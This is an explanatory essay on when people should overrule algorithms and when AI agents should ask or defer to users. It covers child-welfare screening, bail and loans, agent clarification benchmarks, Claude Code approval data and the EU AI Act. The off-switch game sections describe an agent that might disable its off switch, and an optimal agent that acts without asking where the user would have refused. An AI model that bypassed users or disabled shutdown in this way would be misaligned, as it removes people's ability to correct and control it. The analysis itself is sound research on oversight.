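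The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong data. Queries often came back as zero for families that did have a history. Most of the resulting scores were nearly right, but some were far off. This created an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been to see what workers had done when the displayed score was wrong.

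The workers had been taking the tool into account. After it arrived, they screened in the same share of calls overall, about 45%, but more of the high-risk ones and fewer of the low-risk ones. But they did not follow it blindly. They screened in 66% of all calls with a mandatory label, compared with 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited, investigators then offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others. The workers therefore seem to have picked out families who needed help, not just those with a high true score, although the investigators' decisions were also human judgements.

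De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that call workers could still see the correct records in the county's database, which holds hundreds of items on each family. They also heard the call, and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The case is good evidence that people can protect children from a faulty system, but weaker evidence for the value of unrecorded judgement, because much of what the workers needed was on record. The researchers also wonder whether staff who start work after the tool arrives will be as good at noticing its mistakes. If a hotline stopped training people to read the raw records, it might lose this protection and not find out until the next fault.

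### A fixed mix of two opinions

The call workers had useful information and apparently made use of it. Laboratory experiments suggest one reason why people often fail to. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people who receive an algorithm's prediction tend to settle on a compromise between it and their own, and to use the same compromise every time. They call this naïve advice weighting. As a formula,

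final prediction = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction,

where the weight *w* stays the same whether or not the person knows anything that the algorithm does not.

Suppose a system forecasts that a bakery will sell 100 loaves tomorrow, which is right for an ordinary day. The baker, an optimist, would guess 120. Once a year, a street fair outside brings in customers for another 60 loaves. The system has no data on the fair, so it still forecasts 100. The baker knows about the fair and adds 60 to her usual guess, which makes 180. She always settles on the number halfway between the system's forecast and her own guess.

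| | Ordinary day | Day of the fair |
|---|---|---|
| System's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Baker's own forecast | 120 | 180 |
| Half-and-half mix | 110 | 140 |
| System's forecast, plus 60 for the fair | 100 | 160 |
| Loaves customers want | 100 | 160 |

She bakes 10 loaves too many on the ordinary day because she gives weight to her own forecast when she has nothing to add. Her error on the day of the fair is 20 loaves too few, because she gives weight to a system that doesn't take the fair into account. Trusting the system more would reduce the first error but increase the second. No single weight can be right for both days, because the ideal weight on her own forecast is zero on an ordinary day and three quarters on the day of the fair.

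She would do best to start from the system's forecast and adjust it only for the fair. Her estimate of what the fair adds is excellent, but her estimate of ordinary sales is poor, and averaging her forecast with the system's would include both.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment where participants could see an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. Participants did tend towards a constant mix of their own predictions and the algorithm's, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which information the algorithm used, though not how it used it. This reduced error by 25%, presumably because people who know what the algorithm has considered can tell when they have something to add. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their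 private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

The remedy is promising, but it is easier for the baker than for a loan officer. The baker knows from earlier fairs how many extra loaves people buy. An officer who hears that a borrower's business partner is leaving may never have dealt with a similar case, and would have to guess how many points to take off the score.

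Naïve advice weighting could also explain some of the child-welfare results. Suppose a call worker simply averaged her own impression of the family with the displayed score. When the score was too low, her impression would tend to be higher than the score, so she would screen in more of these calls than of others with the same displayed score, even if she never suspected a fault. But De-Arteaga found that, among the calls that should have had a mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If they had been averaging, that share should have fallen with the displayed score.

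### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also go wrong by treating the system's advice as new evidence when it rests on something she has already seen. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the scan that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds are now even, a 50% chance of disease. An AI tool then flags the scan as suspicious, but only because of the same shadow, so the chance is still 50%. If the radiologist treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 90%.

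Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors found a mistake of this type among professional radiologists. According to the abstract of their working paper, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the radiologists did not allow for the overlap between what they knew and what the AI predicted, and they gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes are corrected, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

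Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for failing to allow for overlap between sources of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who imperfectly combine their own information with an AI's. In the model, how much the AI improves a decision depends partly on what it adds to the person's knowledge. A radiologist may therefore get less help from an accurate AI that learned from the same scans she did than from a less accurate one that has access to the patient's blood tests.

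*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) attributes people's underuse of AI mainly to overconfidence in the precision of their own information. If so, a campaign to persuade radiologists that the software is good would miss most of the problem, since they may already trust the software but overrate their own information.

### Displaying the AI's reasoning

Many AI systems built on language models now display a version of the reasoning that led to an answer. In an online experiment with 752 people, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that showing this reasoning made people trust the AI more and use less of what only they knew, even though a user who can read the reasoning can see that it leaves out something she knows.

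Participants played hiring managers who predicted whether each candidate would be hired, and they earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right answer from all three, with personality fit counting the most. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw only education and experience, the same ratings the AI had. In the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. The researchers had chosen the formula's weights so that people working alone would be less accurate than the AI when they couldn't see personality fit and more accurate when they could.

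In every round, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Before the recommendation, one group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, a second watched a short piece of reasoning appear word by word, and a third watched a longer one.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
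| Agreement with the AI, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having personality fit (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups relied less on the AI and became much more accurate once they had the extra rating. But those who saw the reasoning still agreed with the AI more often, although they knew it lacked the most important fact, and they gained less from having that fact. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to how often they agreed.

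The drop in the gain from 18.2 to 15.0 points probably overstates the harm. Each group's gain is its accuracy with the rating minus its accuracy without it. Chen, Gao and Liang report that displaying the reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first 20 rounds, when participants were right to rely on the AI. A group that starts higher has less room to improve, so some of the drop may not come from neglecting personality fit. The higher agreement in the later rounds is more direct evidence of too much trust.

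The task was also artificial, and the participants were members of the public recruited online. They received the decisive fact as a number from 1 to 5, whereas a real interviewer forms an impression whose meaning is uncertain. Chen, Gao and Liang note that experts might resist the AI's reasoning more because they are surer of their own knowledge, or less because it uses the authoritative language of their field.

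The result is compatible with the benefit that Balakrishnan and colleagues found from telling people which facts an algorithm uses. In the hiring experiment everyone already knew which fact the AI lacked, so the reasoning added only an argument for a particular answer. A list of inputs helps a user spot a gap, but a fluent argument may distract her from it. The child-welfare tool gave its users neither a list nor an argument. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that an explanation might have helped the call workers discover the fault, or discouraged them from looking at the original records. The hiring experiment makes the second possibility more plausible than it seemed in 2020.

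### Telling a useful override from a harmful one

How often someone overrides a system is a poor guide to how well she does it. Among the bail judges, the frequency of overrides had no significant relationship with performance. But in a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. A limit on overrides might therefore have helped those employers, but it would have restrained the best judges as much as the worst.

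Whether a person can give a reason for an override is not a reliable guide to whether the override is good, either. A judge who detains a man because he lives in another state can cite a fact that the algorithm left out and anyone can check. The override is fully auditable but still bad, because living in another state is a weak predictor of whether he will misbehave. The better judges' reasons were apparently much harder to reconstruct. An auditor who approved overrides with a documented reason and rejected the rest might have favoured the weaker judges.

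A more useful question is whether the person adds information the system lacks or repeats analysis it has already done. The baker adds information when she allows for the fair, but not when she replaces the system's forecast of ordinary sales with her own. The Chinese loan officers raised profit when they found out why a borrower had been in a lawsuit, and did worse on loans where they asked for figures that the AI had already analysed. Even new information helps only if it predicts the outcome, and the person who has it often cannot tell whether it does.

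People can also override a system too rarely. A user may follow advice she believes is wrong because she fears being blamed if she overrides it and things go badly. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, which fits the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge. A log of overrides does not show what people knew but left unused for this reason.

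People often see only some of their mistakes, which makes it harder to learn from experience when to trust themselves. A bail judge may read in the newspaper about a dangerous man she released, but nothing shows her that she was wrong to detain a harmless one. It is therefore not very surprising that judges with many years on the bench did no better against the algorithm than newer ones.

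## When should an AI agent ask its user or let itself be overruled?

A bail algorithm only makes recommendations, so a judge who knows better can overrule it before anything happens. An AI agent carries out a task itself, for example by sending emails or running commands, and it may finish before its user learns what it is going to do. The user's knowledge then matters only if she put it in the instruction or the agent stops to ask her.

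Suppose a baker tells an agent to order the usual cream for next week. She doesn't mention that the shop will be shut on Thursday and Friday, because everyone she works with knows. The agent orders the full amount. When the cream arrives, she realises what she left out.

### Why instructions leave things out

Software developers make the same kind of omission when they write prompts, the instructions that tell a language model how to behave. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer usually starts with a short prompt, expecting the model to fill gaps with common sense, then looks at some of the output and adds an instruction whenever she sees something wrong. This works for requirements that the model often breaks in an obvious way. It easily misses requirements that apply only sometimes, such as a travel assistant having to mention visas, and those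 that the model rarely breaks but that have serious consequences when it does, such as not suggesting dangerous activities.

People leave things out even when they have the full instruction in front of them. In a study cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), people hired to convey complete instructions through a chat window did so only 34% of the time.

A model can often guess requirements that its user hasn't stated. Yang and colleagues tested three models on 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for those that apply under certain conditions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can probably guess more. But the baker's agent cannot infer from common sense that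 her shop will be shut on Thursday, the way a model can infer that travellers need visas.

A model's guesses about what users want can also change when the model is updated. After one update, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. Writing down every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because the models followed instructions less reliably as the list grew, with performance falling by as much as 19%.

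### What happens when agents ask

An agent can instead ask for the missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 software faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model shortened each report, removing details such as error messages. Agents then tried to fix the faults with the full report, the short report alone, or the short report and the chance to question a simulated user who had the full one.

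Agents fixed up to 74% more faults when they asked questions than when they had only the short report. When asking questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well as it did with the full report, and Meta's weaker Llama 3.1 did 54% as well.

In that test, the researchers required the agents to ask. When they only told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports. When they told it that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask on only 18%, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the full reports. Another model, Qwen 3 Coder, never asked under either instruction.

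Sometimes an agent can discover that it lacks necessary information only after it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed or made unclear. Half the tasks involve writing database queries and half involve changing software. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without help. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

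| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, may ask | Software, full information | Software, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These figures understate how well the agents ask, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of noticing each of four gaps has a 13% chance of noticing all four in one attempt, and about a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three independent attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the query tasks, so its pass rate of 39.3% is roughly as expected.

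When Trinh and colleagues gave the same model the task description but no access to the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts would therefore miss most of what it needs to know in tasks like these.

Asking questions early may work better when the client is human. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations between clients and programmers on the freelance platform Upwork. On average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The researchers turned 100 of these jobs into tests where an agent could question a simulated client before starting work. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, still failed 33 of the tests.

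Asking the user helps only if the agent asks about the right things. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, the best agent asked about only 44.3% of the facts that only the user could supply, and between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and Google's Gemini models too little. Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases overall.

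Requiring an agent to ask its user questions may not help it do what the user wants. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks. Another AI model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and answered the agent's questions. Agents met 68.9% of the requirements when they received the original instructions, but only 44.1% when they received the users' versions. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' versions did not improve, moving from 43.4% to 42.1%.

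One reason is that only 24% of the 609 questions in the main experiment concerned something the user had left out. Another is that omissions caused only some of the lower scores. In 59.9% of the cases where an agent scored lower on the user's version than on the original, it had acted on what the user said and still got it wrong. In 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In another 11.2%, it had stopped because the user wanted to review the work first, which the scoring counted as a failure.

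An AI model played the user in the main experiments on software faults, freelance jobs and websites. This simulated user replies at once and usually has the answer ready. A real client may be busy, or may not have thought about the question until the agent asks it.

### The off-switch game

A question is worth asking if guessing could do harm and the user is likely to give a good answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this trade-off in a model of whether a machine would let people switch it off. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or block it. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be for her.

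Suppose the baker's order is worth +10 to her if the shop opens all week and −20 if it doesn't, because most of the cream will go off. The agent has found a notice about roadworks in her street, and puts the chance that the shop opens all week at 0.6. If it orders the cream without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it proposes the order and waits, the baker, who knows whether she will open all week, approves it only if she will. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6.

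But she may be distracted. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the order is good or bad, deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is better than doing nothing if *e* is below about 0.43. The table shows how the comparison changes when the agent is more confident that the order is good.

| Chance that the order is good | Act | Do nothing | Defer | Deferring is best if *e* is below |
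|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11*e* | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

A confident agent gains from deferring to its user only if she judges accurately. When an order is very likely to be good, she will rarely have a bad one to stop, and nearly all her errors will be refusals of good ones.

If the user never errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, however confident the robot is. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. They also study a human who errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

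σ² × *R* − |μ| × *C*.

Here *C* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *R* is the average rate at which her probability of allowing an action rises with its value. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices depend on how good the action is. The second is the value that would be lost if she made her corrections at random. In the researchers' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school should not offer him an off switch.

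An agent's confidence may also be mistaken. Suppose the baker errs a quarter of the time, and her agent puts the chance of a normal week at 0.9 when it is really 0.6. The agent calculates that acting is worth 7 and deferring 6.25, so it acts. On average she loses 2, whereas deferring would have gained her 2.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and that one with too little confidence will be of little use.

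The model assumes that asking has no downside. If an interruption lowers the baker's payoff by 3, an agent that is rightly 90% confident should not ask, even if she never errs, because deferring to her raises the expected payoff by only 2 compared with acting. The model also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the answer elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

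A more harmless version of this is for the agent to look things up before asking. In the GitHub experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked about four questions per fault, while Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The baker in this example knows everything that matters, but an agent may know things that its user does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the model to such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that even if the user is perfectly rational and shares the agent's goal, it may be best for the agent to act without asking.

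In the main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

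| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, its request gives the user no information about the code. With version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, approving is worth +2 on average, so she approves. The expected value over all four combinations is 1.

They can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0. The expected value is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. The agent therefore runs legacy code without asking even on version 2.0, where the user would have stopped it had she known the code was legacy.

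The paper also proves that if the agent's observations add nothing to what the user's reveal about the situation, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the agent always waits. If the user's observations add nothing to the agent's, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. Between these extremes, giving either side more information never lowers the best value they can achieve together, but it can make the agent wait more or less often.

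In one of their examples, the user at first sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2, and the agent always waits. When she can see the full number, the optimal agent runs one of two types of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. In other examples, the agent also waits less often after the agent itself loses information.

Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the agent can tell the user everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which it always waits. In the file example, it would only have to tell her which type of code it has, and she would then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an expected value of 2. But if the agent can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more message can change its best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

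These results show what can happen, but not how often. Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, free feedback and a user who works out the best strategy, and they leave open whether their examples resemble common situations. In the file example, the agent bypasses the user in order to maximise the stated values. The danger is that those values may leave out something she cares about, such as not having code run on her computer without her permission.

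### What an approval click records

The file example suggests that a request for approval should include what the agent has found, but this helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts.

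Even a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

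Suppose the baker were this unreliable, refusing 3% of good orders and allowing 86.4% of bad ones. If an order had a 0.9 chance of being good, deferring to her would be worth 0.9 × 10 × 0.97 − 0.1 × 20 × 0.864, or about 7. The agent would do just as well by ordering without asking.

Anthropic published these numbers to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company has an interest in the result, and the comparison does not show how often the check would block harmless commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose.

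The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, so they added little protection where it failed. But the experiment is weak evidence about unrecorded judgement, because the danger was visible in the commands themselves. A developer working on her own project might know that an ordinary-looking command would delete the only copy of some data, and the testers had no such knowledge. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

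Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans may contain more mistakes, but a plan also lets users see that a requirement is about to be broken, which is often when people first notice that they had it. What the agent shows users after it acts may matter too. In the website experiment, the simulated users believed that 56% of the failed tasks involving an action, such as sending an email, were done. This fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the site.

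An approval click records that a user allowed a particular action at a particular time, but not whether she read the request, what she knew about the situation, or whether she thought the action was right or just wanted to get on with her work. Often there is no click at all. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing rules that in practice let it run nearly any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

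If the baker's agent displays "Order 40 litres of cream?" and she clicks "approve", the log will be the same whether she checked her opening days or was busy serving a customer. If it instead asks "Will the shop be open every day next week?", she has to supply the fact the agent lacks. Her answer changes the order, and anyone who reads the log later can check it against the days the shop was open.

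## Who answers for a decision whose reasons cannot be written down?

When the baker answers a question about her opening days, she leaves something others can check. Someone who overrules a system because its output feels wrong may leave no record except the decision, and will have little to defend it with if it turns out badly.

The most famous example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who ran the night shift at a bunker near Moscow that checked satellite warnings of a nuclear attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told headquarters that it was a false alarm, and he was right. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

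Petrov later told an interviewer, "I had a funny feeling in my gut" (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Peace Magazine). But he also had reasons he could state. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, not five. He told the BBC that radar operators had seen nothing, and that he doubted whether a real alert could have passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks under those conditions (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). He also knew the equipment well, having spent several weeks debugging the main computer (Chatham House case study). An investigator could have checked each of these reasons the next morning, but nobody can now tell whether his gut feeling added anything to them.

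The popular version of the story also exaggerates what depended on him. Korducki quotes the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig, who says the alert went up the chain of command automatically and Soviet leaders would have waited for actual explosions before firing back.

Petrov received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision, according to the BBC. Forden and colleagues report that he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat because the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. Much of this account relies on what Petrov said years later.

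Petrov put the odds that the alarm was false at only 50–50, so he sounded more certain in his report to headquarters than he was. He told the BBC that if he had passed the warning on, "nobody would have said a word against it".

### Why it is safer to follow the system

An officer who passes on a false alarm can blame the computer, but if he dismisses a real attack, he has to explain why he thought he knew better. A loan officer is in the same position on a smaller scale, because she takes all the blame for a bad loan only if she made it against the system's advice.

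Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Judges in Kentucky set bail over the telephone in a few minutes, and a court employee could tell them whether a points checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law began recommending that judges not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, so a judge who already knew the rating learned nothing new about the defendant. This gave Albright an unusual chance to separate the effect of advice from the effect of information.

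The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. This suggests that the recommendations did more than inform judges, since information alone should have changed little.

The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and the figure of 30% to 40% is adjusted for the cases where they had not. She also checked people charged with minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

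Albright's explanation is that recommendations protect judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake, but a judge who followed a recommendation can point to the legislature that made it. This fits the results, though she did not measure blame. Judges may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but even that requirement may change a decision made in minutes.

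The study also does not show that the judges were wrong to defer. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to follow their algorithm more closely. The loss occurs when the person who defers knows something useful.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default. A person chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as refusing a loan and granting it. If she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, she suffers a personal penalty on top of the ordinary loss from the mistake.

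Suppose refusing a good borrower costs the bank *a*, a default costs it *b*, and the officer suffers an extra penalty *d* if she lends against the system's advice and the borrower defaults. The bank would like her to lend whenever the chance of default is at most *a*/(*a* + *b*). But when the system recommends refusal, she lends only if the chance is at most

*a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*).

With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *d* = 5, the bank's limit is 20% and hers is 10%. If she considers everything, including the system's advice, and puts an applicant's chance of default at 15%, she will refuse him. Refusing costs the bank 0.85 on average, whereas lending would have cost 0.6, so the bank gets no benefit from her correct judgement of the applicant.

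The bank's overall loss depends on which recommendations she is afraid to overrule. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the person and the system each receive a different warning number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The system recommends the safe option if its number is above one half, but does not reveal the number. With the same costs as before, the bank's average loss per applicant is as follows.

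| How the officer decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Alone, without a recommendation | 0.40 |
| With a recommendation and no fear of blame | 0.20 |
| Never lends when the system recommends refusal | 0.225 |
| Always does what the system recommends | 0.625 |

The loan officer's fear of lending against the system's advice does little harm here. The large loss comes when she also stops refusing applicants the system approves, because her own warning number then affects no decisions. Albright's explanation suggests she might do this because an officer who can blame the system for a loan it recommended has less reason to refuse it. The bank could make the system more cautious, but that would only bring the loss back to 0.40, which the system could achieve without her.

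McLaughlin and Spiess propose that a system should sometimes output "don't know". This withholds some information, but the officer can then use her own information without overruling the system. They prove that, in their model, a penalty for departing from advice can never help the organisation and does more damage where outcomes are hard to predict. They do not measure how large the penalty is in any workplace.

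### Laws that refuse a bare hunch

A bank might conclude that it should protect staff from blame and let them act on feelings they cannot explain. American courts have mostly refused a similar request from the police.

In 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, noticed two men on a street corner. He later testified that he could not say precisely what had first drawn his attention to them. He kept watching and saw them take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted them down and found guns.

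The Supreme Court upheld the search in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), but ruled that an officer must be able to justify a search with "specific and articulable facts." An honest hunch is not enough. The court reasoned that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches means little unless a judge can later check whether a search was reasonable. If an officer's good faith were sufficient, it said, that protection would depend on the discretion of the police.

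The rule still leaves room for experience. The court allowed McFadden to infer more from the pacing than a passer-by might have. His first impression was useful because it led him to keep watching until he had facts to report. Similarly, a loan officer who senses that something is wrong can ask for another bank statement before she refuses anyone.

Unexplained discretion has a worse record in jury selection. American lawyers may remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, and prosecutors often used this power to keep black people off juries. The prosecutor in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) removed all four black people from the pool, and an all-white jury convicted a black man. The Supreme Court ruled that when circumstances suggest a racial motive, the prosecutor must give a reason unrelated to race.

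There is a strong objection to trusting judgements that an institution's staff cannot put into words. The people harmed are often from groups that staff have long been quick to distrust. A prosecutor who rejects a juror from such a group may sincerely believe that he is responding to the juror's manner.

But requiring a reason does not always expose the prejudice. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Supreme Court accepted as neutral a prosecutor's statement that he had removed a juror for his long, unkempt hair and his beard. It held that a reason did not have to be persuasive, or even plausible, to be neutral, although a judge could still find it to be a pretext. Counting decisions may be more effective, because an auditor who compares how often a prosecutor removes black and white jurors, or how often an officer overrules the system for applicants from different neighbourhoods, can find a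 suspicious pattern without knowing the reason for any single decision.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used for hiring, education and judging whether people can repay loans. Its rules on records and human involvement concern the system much more than the person overseeing it. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

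| Article | Main requirement | What it means for unrecorded judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | The log need not include a person's reasons |
| 14 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it | People must be able to override it, but the article does not make them explain why |
| 26 | Deployers must give oversight to competent people with the necessary training, authority and support, and keep the logs for at least six months | An employer must give the overseer real authority |
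| 86 | A person seriously affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Someone may have to put the reasons into words afterwards |

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* says overseers should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an AI system's output. It also says they should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, but it does not warn them against overruling a good system for bad reasons.

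Article 12 comes closest to requiring a record of human judgement in its rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The log must name the people who checked a match, so an investigator will know whom to ask but not what those people saw.

Article 86 may not fill this gap, because the right it gives covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a system's output. Suppose a system recommends a loan and the officer refuses it because the applicant seemed evasive. If the right applied, the applicant could ask for the main elements of the decision, and the bank would have to say something about the officer's impression of him. But the bank could argue that the refusal was not based on the output, since the officer rejected it.

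Most of these duties do not yet apply because the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 12, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the delay does not by itself determine when people can start using the right to an explanation.

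### When the overseer has little control

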